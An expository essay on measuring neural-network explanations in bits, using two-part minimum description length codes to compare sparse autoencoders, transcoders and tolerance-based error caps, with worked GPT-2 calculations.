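# Charging for error when explanations of neural networks are measured in bits

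## What a two-part code is and what it describes in a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI, try to explain how a trained neural network works by breaking it into simpler parts. Anyone with the model file can inspect the network's artificial neurons and the numerical weights that connect them, but a large network has billions of weights, and many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore fit simpler substitutes to the network and study those. So far, every substitute has left something unexplained. Two methods are hard to compare when they differ both in how simple their parts are and in how much they leave unexplained.

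Information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, can put an explanation's complexity and its error on one scale. It treats the explanation as a message that lets a receiver rebuild what the network does. The sender, who knows the network, first describes the simple parts and then sends the corrections needed where those parts are not quite right. This kind of message is called a two-part code, and its description length is the number of bits it takes under a coding scheme that the sender and receiver have agreed on.

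### Bits and code lengths

One bit settles a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Picking one item from a list of eight takes three bits, since 2³ = 8, and picking one from a list of M takes log₂ M. When some items are more likely than others, the sender can make messages shorter on average by giving short codewords to the common items and long ones to the rare items, as Morse code does. The best length for an item of probability p is −log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth and about 6.6 bits for one hundredth.

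Grünwald calls this match between probabilities and code lengths the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. It rests on the Kraft inequality. If a receiver is to read codewords one after another without separators, and codeword i has length ℓᵢ, then the sum of 2^(−ℓᵢ) over all codewords cannot exceed 1. Shortening one codeword therefore eventually requires lengthening another. Any probability distribution determines a set of code lengths, and vice versa. Only the lengths matter, so nobody has to write out the codewords. The lengths can include fractions of a bit, because rounding adds at most one bit to a whole message.

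The sender and receiver must agree on the code before they see the data. If they chose it afterwards, as Grünwald points out, they could always assign the codeword "1" to whatever turned up and report a description length of one bit. A code fixed in advance can shorten at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all strings of a given length by more than k bits. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on a sequence of fair coin tosses is therefore below one in a million.

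The statistician Jorma Rissanen built a theory of inference on these ideas in 1978, under the name minimum description length, or MDL. Its broad claim, as Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, put it, is that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. In the two-part version the quantity to minimise is

L(data) = L(model) + L(data given model).

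The first term in the length of a two-part code is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis. The second is the number needed to recover the data exactly, given the hypothesis. If the hypothesis assigns the data a probability, this second term is −log₂ of that probability. Grünwald illustrates the sum with a curve drawn through scattered points. The sender states the coefficients of a polynomial and then only the gaps between the curve and the points. A polynomial of higher degree takes more bits to state but leaves smaller gaps, so the shortest total usually comes from an intermediate degree.

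L(model) is the problematic term. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very short under one code and very long under another, so a careless choice of code makes the procedure arbitrary. Neural networks make this harder because their weights are real numbers, which a sender has to round before stating them. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, note that the choice of precision itself shifts the balance between the two terms. They prefer a prequential code, in which the sender doesn't send the model and the receiver repeats the training step by step on the data decoded so far. That suits questions about learning, but an interpretability researcher wants the model's parts stated, so the two-part code is the natural one for her even though it is usually not the shortest.

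### A rule with ten exceptions

An invented example illustrates the two terms. Suppose a system has answered 1,024 yes/no questions, and the receiver has the questions in order but not the answers. Without a rule for predicting the answers, each one takes one bit, so the message takes 1,024 bits.

Suppose the sender has found a rule that gives the right answer in 1,014 cases and the wrong one in 10. She and the receiver agreed beforehand on a catalogue of 2²⁰ candidate rules, so naming this one takes 20 bits. The receiver applies the rule and gets 1,024 predictions, but does not know which are wrong. The sender first gives the number of exceptions, which takes about 10 bits if every value from 0 to 1,024 gets an equally long codeword. Then she identifies the ten exceptions. There are about 3.3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 items out of 1,024, so this takes about 78 bits, the base-2 logarithm of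 that number. The receiver flips those ten answers and has the original list. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, encode binary strings the same way, first giving the number of 1s and then identifying the string among all those with that many.

The whole message takes about 108 bits, less than a ninth of the original 1,024, so the rule is well worth having. But although the rule is 99% right, only 20 of the 108 bits state it, and the other 88 correct its ten errors. Someone who published the rule and its 20 bits, and mentioned the errors only as a percentage, would have accounted for less than a fifth of the message.

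Almost all of those bits specify where the errors are. We can also calculate the length from probabilities. If the receiver treats each prediction as wrong with probability 10/1,024, each error takes 6.7 bits to encode, and each correct prediction takes 0.014 bits because the receiver still needs confirmation that it is correct. The ten errors take 67 bits and the 1,014 correct predictions take 14, for a total of 81, close to the 78 from counting.

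A better rule is worth its price only up to a point. Adding two more imaginary rules to the example gives these totals:

| Rule | Bits to state it | Wrong answers | Bits to correct it | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | 1,024 |
| Short rule | 20 | 10 | 88 | 108 |
| Longer rule | 60 | 2 | 29 | 89 |
| Perfect rule | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

The perfect rule has a slightly larger total than even the short rule. Its total still includes 10 bits for the number of exceptions, since the receiver has to learn that there are none. We would choose the short rule if we compared only rule length, and the perfect rule if we compared only accuracy. The rule in between has the smallest total, which we can know only by counting the bits needed for the corrections.

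### What there is to describe in a network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers for a token at a given place in the network are its activations there. In GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the main list has 768 numbers per token. A layer usually contains two components: attention, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. After the last layer, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2) a probability of coming next.

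These output probabilities are already a code. If the network gives probability 1/8 to the token that comes next, that token takes 3 bits to encode. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states that the cross-entropy loss on a token, a standard measure of prediction error in training, is the length of that token's codeword. Researchers often use natural logarithms, which give the length in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

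The word "model" in MDL can mislead here. In statistics, the model is the hypothesis and the data come from the world. In interpretability, the data come from the network, which is also called a model, and the hypothesis is the researcher's explanation of it. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the formula this way in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Their first term is the complexity of the explanation, and their second is the length of the corrections needed to make it match the network. They also observe that the researcher has a full description of the system, unlike a statistician with noisy measurements. A mismatch between an explanation and an activation therefore can't be attributed to measurement noise, as a mismatch between a curve and a data point may be.

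### Sparse substitutes and what they leave over

The most widely used substitute is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train to rebuild the activations at one place from a few active ingredients. An encoder turns the activation vector x, say GPT-2's 768 numbers, into a much longer list z of perhaps 25,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

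x̂ = Dz + c.

The columns of D are the directions, c is a constant offset, x̂ is the reconstruction, and x − x̂ is the residual. The fitted list of directions is the dictionary, and each entry is a feature, active on some tokens and inactive on the rest. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that good reconstruction does not show that the network itself uses those directions.

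Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe an SAE as a way of sending activations to a friend. The sender transmits the feature activations and the decoder that turns them back into a vector. This message also has two parts, but neither corrects the error in the friend's approximation, which only has to stay within a fixed limit, called a tolerance. In the toy example, this would be like sending only the rule and agreeing that ten errors in 1,024 are acceptable.

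A transcoder has the same sparse form as an SAE, but it predicts a component's output from its input. The component is usually an MLP. A transcoder can therefore stand in for a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE only re-expresses the activations at one point. A crosscoder uses a single set of features to reconstruct the activations at several layers, so researchers don't have to find the same feature again in each layer. A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

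Swapping such substitutes into the network produces a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention components in place. Errors compound in such a model because each layer receives input that already contains small errors from earlier layers. With their largest transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The team kept only prompts where the original model's prediction was correct but its confidence was below 80%, which excluded the easiest ones.

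To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes to their circuit diagrams. Each error node holds the part of an activation that the features do not reconstruct. With these nodes included and the attention patterns frozen, the outputs on that prompt exactly match the original network's.

### L0, FVU and KL divergence

Published results often include L0, the average number of features active per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the example of an open-source GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and a dictionary of 25,000 features.

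The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, measures the residual in the activations:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the mean activation. Zero means perfect reconstruction. A value of 1 is what one would get by always guessing the mean, and a sufficiently bad substitute can score above 1. The GPT-2 SAE explains 93% of the variance, so its FVU is 0.07.

KL divergence compares two probability distributions, here the output probabilities P of the original network and Q of the replacement model:

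KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) · log₂ [P(token) / Q(token)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per token needed to code tokens drawn from P with a code built for Q. If the original network gives three tokens the probabilities P = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the replacement gives them Q = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), the code built for P averages 1.5 bits per token and the code built for Q averages 1.75, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

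FVU and KL divergence can rank the same substitutes in opposite orders. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with a cruder substitute that keeps only the most active of the MLP's own neurons and passes the result through one trained linear map. The transcoders rebuilt the activations much better (lower FVU) but the network's predictions worse (higher KL divergence). Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure in the transcoders is irrelevant to what the network does. The result also means that a count of bits has to treat the residual in the activations and the residual in the outputs as separate items, because the size of one can't be inferred from the size of the other.

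Of the three numbers, only KL divergence is measured in bits. If an SAE has 65 active features and leaves 7% of the variance unexplained, its list looks short and its remainder looks small, but the two are in different units and can't be added. The ten exceptions also looked small, at 1% of the answers, but they took up most of the message once it was written in a fixed code. When a researcher reports a short explanation and a leftover, we therefore still need to know how many bits it takes to encode the leftover.

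## Deciding what must be rebuilt, and whether error is charged or capped

The number of bits needed to correct an explanation's errors depends on what the receiver must recover. An SAE's reconstruction may need long corrections if she must recover every activation in a layer, but short ones if she needs only the network's next-token probabilities. We also have to decide whether small errors need correcting. Two totals based on different decisions about what to recover or which errors to correct measure different messages, so it makes little sense to compare them.

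### The choice of target

The least demanding target is the activations at one place in the network on some stated text, which is what an SAE rebuilds. This target doesn't cover how earlier layers produced those activations or what later layers do with them. It also treats errors of the same size alike, so an error that no later layer responds to takes as many bits to correct as one that changes the network's answer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks many flaws are acceptable with this target, because the features only have to express what the activations contain, and a readable, accurate list of features won't mislead us about that.

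Olah is more worried about transcoders, where the target is the function that takes a component's inputs to its outputs. His example is a layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per number. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovers those neurons almost exactly. Olah then made about 5% of the training inputs identical, with ones in the first three positions and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that detects this one input and produces its output in a single step. The layer has no such mechanism, but the shortcut uses one active feature where the layer's actual mechanism uses three. The outputs still fit, so a count of bits on that sample would favour the wrong mechanism. Olah largely removed the extra feature by expanding the target to include the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when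 each input changes slightly, and penalising differences from it.

Even a perfect match at every layer does not determine the order of the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a hand-built two-layer network with four true/false inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks that both answers are yes. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs, under enough pressure towards sparsity, rebuilt both layers' outputs perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, removing the second layer's only neuron destroys the answer. But if the target is the activations on those 16 inputs, the residual is zero, so the missing step incurs no charge.

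Requiring only the output probabilities constrains the explanation even less, since any program that gives the same probabilities will do, just as many sorting algorithms return the same sorted list. The advantage is that this target ignores harmless errors inside the network, which an activation target would count in full. A single stated behaviour is an even narrower target. If we want to know only whether the network closes an open bracket, the receiver needs no information about its other predictions. A separate method called surprise accounting counts the bits for this case.

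A receiver who has the weights can run the network and compute everything else, so the weights seem the safest target, but choosing them doesn't settle how to divide them into parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces that add up to the originals. They looked for a split in which only a few pieces matter on any one input, and they point out that a worthless split can also meet this condition. It has one piece for each input in the dataset, which gives the right output on that input by itself, and a last piece equal to whatever is missing from the true weights, which is counted as unimportant on every input. The pieces add up to the true weights, the outputs match and only one piece is in use at a time, but the pieces are a lookup table that one could build without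 looking inside the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring that, on any input, the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, wholly or in part, without changing the output. A piece invented for one input would interfere with the others and fail this requirement. They concede that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, which is what they want.

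The target therefore has to match the claim. Rebuilding a layer's activations may be enough for a claim about what the layer represents. A claim about how a network reaches an answer requires rebuilding the functions of its components and checking them on altered inputs as well as natural ones, because every lookup table described above fits the data it was built for.

### Tolerances

Ayonrinde and colleagues cap the error. They define the minimum description length of activations x as

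MDL_ε(x) = min DL(SAE), subject to Loss(x, x̂) < ε,

where DL is the description length and ε is the tolerance. The loss can be the squared error of the reconstruction, or the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the true activations. They train a set of SAEs that meet the tolerance, round the feature activations about as coarsely as it permits, count the bits for each SAE and keep the shortest. Error inside the tolerance costs nothing. In their experiment on images of handwritten digits the tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150, and an SAE with a tenth of that error would have gained no credit for it.

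That did little harm in the experiment, because all the SAEs they compared had about the same error. It matters more when the errors differ, as in their GPT-2 calculation, which compares an SAE that explains 93% of the variance with a lossless encoding of the activations. They admit that this comparison is "slightly unfair".

A tolerance also holds only for the inputs on which someone has checked it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, require every number in a substitute's output to lie within a distance δ of the true one, across a region of inputs built from synonyms of the words in a sentence. For GPT-2's SAEs and transcoders, the smallest δ they could guarantee grew in later layers. The errors they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so the proof method alone does not explain the growth. When they retrained one GPT-2 SAE to account for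 such regions, the δ they could guarantee fell by about 90%. The usual measure, average error on unaltered text, would not have shown the problem or most of the improvement.

Gauderis and colleagues start from the two-part sum. They write

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour given explanation),

and call the first term complexity and the correction term faithfulness. The second name is a little confusing, since a larger value means a less faithful explanation. They then set the sum aside. They measure the error with a distance, such as squared error or KL divergence, put a limit on it and minimise complexity alone. So although correction has its own term in their equation, error below the limit is as free for them as it is for Ayonrinde and colleagues.

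Their limit does cover more than outputs. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is compositionally faithful if a reader could also rebuild each component's function from the explanation of that component. With a tolerance, the condition is

d(f, f̂) ≤ ε for every component f,

where f̂ is the rebuilt function and d measures the distance between the two. Gauderis and colleagues want to exclude empty descriptions. It is true of every component that it is "a mathematical function", but nobody could rebuild one from that.

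This stricter condition would rule out the lookup table in the two-layer example, provided that d also compares the functions on altered inputs. We can't use a first-layer feature that writes the final answer to work out what the second layer would do if its input changed. But explaining each component by itself misses patterns that run across several layers. Gauderis and colleagues accept this limitation in their comparison of methods, where they class transcoders as matching the network component by component, and attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another) as matching it only as a whole.

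They also say that rebuilding every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when ε is zero, but with a positive tolerance, errors can build up through the network. As a rough calculation, suppose 18 components run one after another, each adds an error of at most ε, and none enlarges the error it receives. The final error is then at most 18ε. If each component can enlarge an incoming error by half, the limit rises to about 2,950ε. These are worst cases, since real errors may partly cancel, but a small tolerance on each component does not by itself guarantee a small error in the output, so the output error needs to be checked separately.

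### Whether a noiseless network makes the charge unnecessary

Gauderis and colleagues separate the two terms because the network, unlike a statistician's data, is fully known and has no measurement noise. A statistician has reason to leave some residual, since a curve that passes through every data point has probably fitted the noise too. But an explanation of a network that left no residual would be acceptable.

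This seems right, and it is a good reason to demand very low error, but it doesn't follow that the remaining error should add no bits to the total.

The two-part sum does not depend on chance. Grünwald explains that in MDL, noise means the bits still to send once the receiver has the model. It depends only on the chosen model and the observed data, which need not come from any true distribution. One of his examples of compressible data is the digits of π, which involve no chance. If a program printed a million digits of π and got 50 of them wrong, a receiver who wanted the true digits would still need 50 corrections, even though π is fully known.

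Complete knowledge of a network does not prevent overfitting either. Olah knew everything about his absolute-value layer, which contained no noise, but his transcoder still memorised an input that happened to be repeated. We may be able to run a network on any text we like, but we still compare it with an explanation on only a sample of that text.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which is about training networks in general, contains a better argument for caps. Ramirez and colleagues argue that when a requirement is not negotiable, researchers should state it as a limit instead of adding a weighted penalty to the training loss. Others can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and anyone who relaxes the limit does so openly. Lowering a penalty's weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. The same could apply to explanations. If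 an explanation would be useless for its purpose above a certain error, a cap expresses this and a sum does not. Ramirez and colleagues do not extend their argument to quantities that are merely desirable, for which they think a penalty may well be the better choice.

### When a cap and a sum disagree

Suppose method A's explanation takes 900 bits and leaves a residual of 300 bits, while method B's takes 1,000 bits and leaves 100. If we cap the residual at 300 bits, both methods qualify, and we choose A because its explanation is shorter. If we instead minimize the sum of explanation and residual, we choose B, which takes 1,100 bits against A's 1,200. The extra 100 bits in B's explanation save 200 bits of correction, but under the 300-bit cap that saving doesn't affect the choice. With a cap of 200 bits, A would not qualify and we would choose B.

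We can write both rules as minimising explanation + w × residual, where w is the weight on the residual. A and B tie when w is one half, and we prefer A below that and B above it. Choosing A because of the cap therefore amounts to counting a bit of residual as less than half a bit of explanation. When a message has to carry both, there is no reason to count them differently, because each bit takes up the same room, so w is one.

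When an explanation and its error are both measured in bits, there is no need to search for a weight to combine them. This also answers one of the complaints that Ramirez and colleagues make about weighted sums. They say that a weight usually has no meaning of its own, because the terms it joins have different units, and that finding a good one takes trial and error. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a weight that gave a network the desired sparsity.

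Their other complaint still applies. In a convex problem, they show, some weight leads to the same solution as the cap. For our purposes convex means roughly that each further cut in the residual takes at least as many bits of explanation as the one before. Without convexity there may be no such weight. We can see this by adding a method C to the invented comparison:

| Method | Explanation (bits) | Residual (bits) | Sum (bits) | Chosen under |
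|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | a cap of 300, or any weight below ½ |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | a cap of 200, or any weight above ½ |
| C | 960 | 220 | 1,180 | a cap of 250, but no weight |

C beats A only if the weight is above three quarters and beats B only if the weight is below one third, so no weight lets it beat both. Someone who considered only weighted sums would never choose C, even though it has the shortest explanation of any method with a residual under 250 bits.

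*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* reports that as the model is allowed to become more complex, the length of the shortest two-part code can follow a curve of essentially any non-increasing shape, so we shouldn't count on convexity. The result is about ideal codes, whose lengths no program can compute in general, but it gives no reason to expect a well-behaved curve in practice. In favour of the sum, the paper also reports that at each limit on the model's complexity, a model that gives the shortest two-part code fits the data essentially as well as any other within the limit. In that theory, the explanation is capped and the error is charged.

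Even with the weight fixed at one, the comparison depends on the amount of text, because the residual grows with it. Suppose the residuals of A and B came from 1,000 tokens, at 0.3 and 0.1 bits per token, and that the explanations stay the same length however much text there is. The totals are equal at 500 tokens, and A has the lower total on anything shorter. Since the number of tokens acts as a weight on the error, a researcher who reports a sum has to report that number too.

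A sum can also favour an explanation that explains very little. A method with a 100-bit explanation and a 950-bit residual would beat B by 50 bits, although nearly all of its message consists of corrections. If that is unacceptable, we can exclude such methods by capping the residual, then compare the rest by their full totals, including their residuals. With a cap of 300 bits, this selects B.

### The weights as an error-free message

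The network's own weights are a message that leaves no residual for any of these targets. A receiver who has the weights and the input text, and does the arithmetic the same way as the sender, can compute every activation and output exactly. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presents a method that splits a network's weights into parts by minimising a description length. In the limiting case where a coefficient α in that length is zero, all the parts merge and the method returns the original weights.

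The message is long but finite. Many current language models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for an exponent that sets the rough size, and seven for the remaining digits. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the sign and the digits hardly compress, but that each exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information, since a few values are very common and most never occur. *ZipServ* (2026) finds much the same in models from several families and puts the theoretical compressed size at about 10.6 bits per weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 85 billion bits instead of 128 billion.

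Even this is only an upper limit. With the prequential code from the previous section, the receiver obtains the trained weights without being sent them. Yang and colleagues prove that the extra length of such a code, compared with coding the same data using the finished network, is an upper bound on the description length of the weights. They measure that length relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce. A network trained with a simple recipe on a modest amount of data might therefore have an exact description much shorter than its file.

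A description that claims to compress what a network does must take fewer bits in total than the network's weights. The smallest GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, which take about 4 billion bits even at 32 bits each. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that the feature activations of their GPT-2 SAE take 1,405 bits per token, for a single layer and before any correction. By a rough calculation, those activations take more bits than the entire network once the text is about 3 million tokens long, even if the bits needed to send the text are counted with the weights. The researchers who built the two-layer example also trained transcoders for GPT-2, and used 100 million tokens.

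On a large enough text, then, an SAE is not the shortest way to convey a layer's activations, so it needs some justification besides total length. Nobody understands a network just by receiving its weights, so measuring explanations in bits also requires a rule about their form. Ayonrinde and colleagues require features that a person can understand one at a time. Gauderis and colleagues add a separate term for relating the parts to human concepts, but they don't measure it. Total length is useful for comparing explanations that already satisfy such a rule. The ceiling doesn't matter for short texts, because sending the activations directly takes fewer bits than sending the network.

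In a small worked example, Gauderis and colleagues use the undivided network as the baseline. The network is a linear classifier that turns 64 input numbers into four scores, for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire in a diagram of the classifier. The classifier takes 2,096 bits as a single block and 1,824 with separate parts for animals and colours. Cutting a connection between the two parts reduces this to 1,744. Gauderis and colleagues treat the cut as leaving the classifier's behaviour unchanged, so there is no residual to add. If the cut had changed the scores slightly, a cap on error could still have allowed it without adding bits. If the bits needed to correct the error were added to the total instead, the cut would be worth making only if the corrections took fewer than the 80 bits it saves.

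## Charging for the dictionary and the feature activations

The explanation in an SAE's message consists of the dictionary, which the sender transmits once, and a list of active features and their values for every token. Methods that divide up the weights have similar components, since Bushnaq and colleagues describe a network by its pieces and by which of them matter on each input. Several published counts for SAEs include the lists but omit the dictionary, so they understate how many bits an explanation with a large dictionary takes.

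### Listing the active features

Suppose 65 features are active on a token, out of a dictionary of 25,000. If every feature has an equally long codeword, naming one takes log₂ 25,000 bits, or about 14.6. The sender also has to state how active the feature is, and if she rounds this to one of 2^B levels, it takes another B bits. Writing D for the number of features in the dictionary, the list for an average token takes about

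L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

Ayonrinde and colleagues give this as an upper bound. It is higher than necessary partly because a list has an order, which takes bits to convey but doesn't affect the reconstruction. Naming the 65 features one by one takes 950 bits, while naming them as an unordered set, like the ten exceptions in the toy example, takes about 648. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) counts sets this way for a vision model. But the bound leaves out the number of active features, which the sender has to state because it usually varies from token to token. Stating it takes at most 15 bits here.

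The bound depends on the dictionary's size only through its logarithm, so it penalizes large dictionaries only slightly. Doubling the dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 features adds one bit per active feature. With B = 7, doubling still lowers the bound if the larger dictionary reaches the same error with 62 active features instead of 65.

### Entropies and rounding

The bound treats all features as equally likely to be active and all values as equally common. If the receiver knows how often each value of each feature occurs, the sender can use shorter codewords for the common ones. The average length is then the entropy

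H = −Σᵢ Σᵥ pᵢ(v) log₂ pᵢ(v),

where i runs over the features, v runs over the rounded values including zero, and pᵢ(v) is the fraction of tokens on which feature i has value v. Every feature adds something to this sum on every token, because the receiver needs to know that the inactive ones are inactive.

To estimate the saving roughly, suppose all 25,000 features are active equally often. Each is then active on 0.26% of tokens, and stating which ones are active takes 0.026 bits per feature, or 652 bits in total, almost the same as naming the set of active features directly. If a fifth of the features instead account for four fifths of the activity, the total falls to 574 bits. The values take another 455 bits at 7 bits each, and fewer if some values are more common than others. A feature that is only ever on or off needs no bits for its value, and the entropy reflects this automatically.

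Entropies can also separate lists that have the same bound. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁. The activation f₁ + f₂ also equals 4f₁ + f₃. Both lists have two active features and give the same reconstruction, so L0 and the bound don't distinguish them. But if the coefficient of f₁ is usually near 1 and rarely near 4, the second list takes more bits because it uses a rare value.

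Adding up the entropies of separate features ignores that some features tend to be active together. A joint code could be shorter by exploiting this. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the longer code because it fits their requirement that a person can understand the features one at a time.

The entropy is the length of a message only if the receiver already has the frequencies. Otherwise the sender has to transmit them too. With 128 possible values per feature and 16 bits for each frequency, the tables for 25,000 features take about 51 million bits. The sender can avoid most of this by using a simple formula for the shape of each distribution, or by letting the receiver update her estimates as she decodes. Computing the entropy from the same text that the message describes leaves out the bits needed to convey the frequencies.

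Both counts depend on B. Removing one bit of precision saves 65 bits per token in the GPT-2 example, but doubles the rounding step, which roughly quadruples the squared rounding error. Ayonrinde and colleagues round as coarsely as their tolerance permits before computing the entropy.

If we follow this rule literally, error below the tolerance has some effect on the bit count, because a more accurate SAE allows coarser rounding before its error reaches the limit. But this is an awkward way to reward accuracy, because a large improvement in the reconstruction might save only a bit or two per active feature, and the amount depends on how close the SAE already was to the limit.

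### The GPT-2 count

The figures of 65 active features and 25,000 directions come from the open-source GPT-2 SAE for layer 8. Ayonrinde and colleagues set B to 7, which corresponds to 8-bit numbers without the sign bit, because feature activations are never negative. They compare the result with two extremes. One sends the 768 raw activations. The other is a "one-hot" code, whose dictionary has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so exactly one feature is active at a time.

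| Code | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One-hot, as published | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |
| One-hot, by the bound | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The published one-hot figure is a mistake. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts, so naming one takes 128 × 15.6 = 1,999 bits. The bound adds 7 bits for the value, but the published figure was calculated by multiplying by 7. When a reader tried to reproduce it online, got 1,999 and asked what had gone wrong, the authors replied that they had also multiplied by 7, for the number of bits in a float. They added that the value could arguably be left out in this case, and that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE's 1,405.

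That is true, but the correction changes the comparison. At 13,993 bits, the one-hot code looks ten times as long as the SAE's and much longer than the raw activations. Corrected to 2,006 bits, it is only 43% longer than the SAE's and less than half as long as the raw activations.

Even 2,006 bits is too high if the sender is describing a whole text. Once the receiver knows which entry applied to the first 99 tokens, she needs only the hundredth token, which takes 15.6 bits, to find the next entry. The lookup table's feature lists are therefore about 90 times shorter than the SAE's. The table should be rejected because its dictionary is enormous, but this comparison leaves out the size of the dictionary.

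Ayonrinde and colleagues also class the code for raw activations as lossless, but storing each number in 7 bits already rounds it. Raw activations can also be negative, so the same precision with a sign would take 8 bits per number, or 6,144 bits in all. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured the storage needed for GPT-2's activations at layer 6. Stored as 16-bit numbers and compressed with an ordinary file compressor, they took 1,419 bytes per token, or 11,352 bits. Yeung also put each of the 768 coordinates on a common scale, rounded it to 4 bits and compressed the result. This took 303.8 bytes per token, or 2,430 bits, and the error vector was about a tenth as long as the activation vector.

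Depending on the precision, the raw activations could take from about 2,400 to 11,400 bits. The SAE's list is 3.8 times shorter than the published baseline but only 1.7 times shorter than Yeung's 4-bit code. This comparison is rough because the layers differ and neither code includes corrections for its error, which for the SAE is 7% of the variance. But it shows that a fair baseline has to use rounded activations.

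*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) has the same gap, in a setting where someone might actually send the message. It considers AI agents that pass activations to one another, and uses the bound to estimate the bandwidth they would need to send SAE features instead, with 12 bits to identify each feature out of 4,096. It acknowledges that its experiments don't include a quantised code that uses the same number of bits.

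### Spreading the dictionary over tokens

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition of description length but leave it out of their calculations. Their reason is that the feature lists grow with the dataset while the decoder stays the same size, so with enough data the lists make up most of the description length. They don't say how much data is enough.

We can estimate it for the GPT-2 example. Each of the 25,000 directions has 768 coordinates. At 8 bits per coordinate, which is an assumption, the dictionary takes

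25,000 × 768 × 8 ≈ 154 million bits.

The feature lists take 1,405 bits per token, so the dictionary is as long as the lists for about 109,000 tokens. The encoder adds nothing, because the receiver never has to run it. If the text has N tokens, the full explanation takes 1,405 + 154 million/N bits per token:

| Tokens in the text | Dictionary, bits per token | Lists and dictionary, bits per token | Dictionary's share |
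|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15,360 | 16,765 | 92% |
| 100,000 | 1,536 | 2,941 | 52% |
| 1 million | 154 | 1,559 | 10% |
| 10 million | 15 | 1,420 | 1% |
| 100 million | 2 | 1,407 | 0.1% |

On a text shorter than about 39,000 tokens, sending the raw activations at 7 bits each would take fewer bits than using the SAE. Compared with Yeung's 4-bit code, the SAE takes fewer bits only on texts longer than about 150,000 tokens.

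Dropping the dictionary is therefore reasonable from about a million tokens. Beyond about 3 million, though, sending the whole network takes fewer bits than using the SAE. Only in the fairly narrow range between them is the dictionary small enough to ignore and the SAE still the shortest way to convey the activations. The upper limit doesn't matter if the aim is only to compare SAEs with one another. Ignoring the dictionary on 100 million tokens then carries little risk, provided that its size stays fixed as the text grows.

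The one-hot code breaks that condition. Suppose we give it entries only for the contexts that occur in a text of a million tokens. Naming an entry then takes 20 bits, but the dictionary must contain a million vectors of 5,376 bits each, at 7 bits per coordinate. The total is 5,396 bits per token, slightly more than sending the raw activations. More data won't help, because every new token needs a new entry. Only the charge for the dictionary completely removes the lookup table's apparent advantage.

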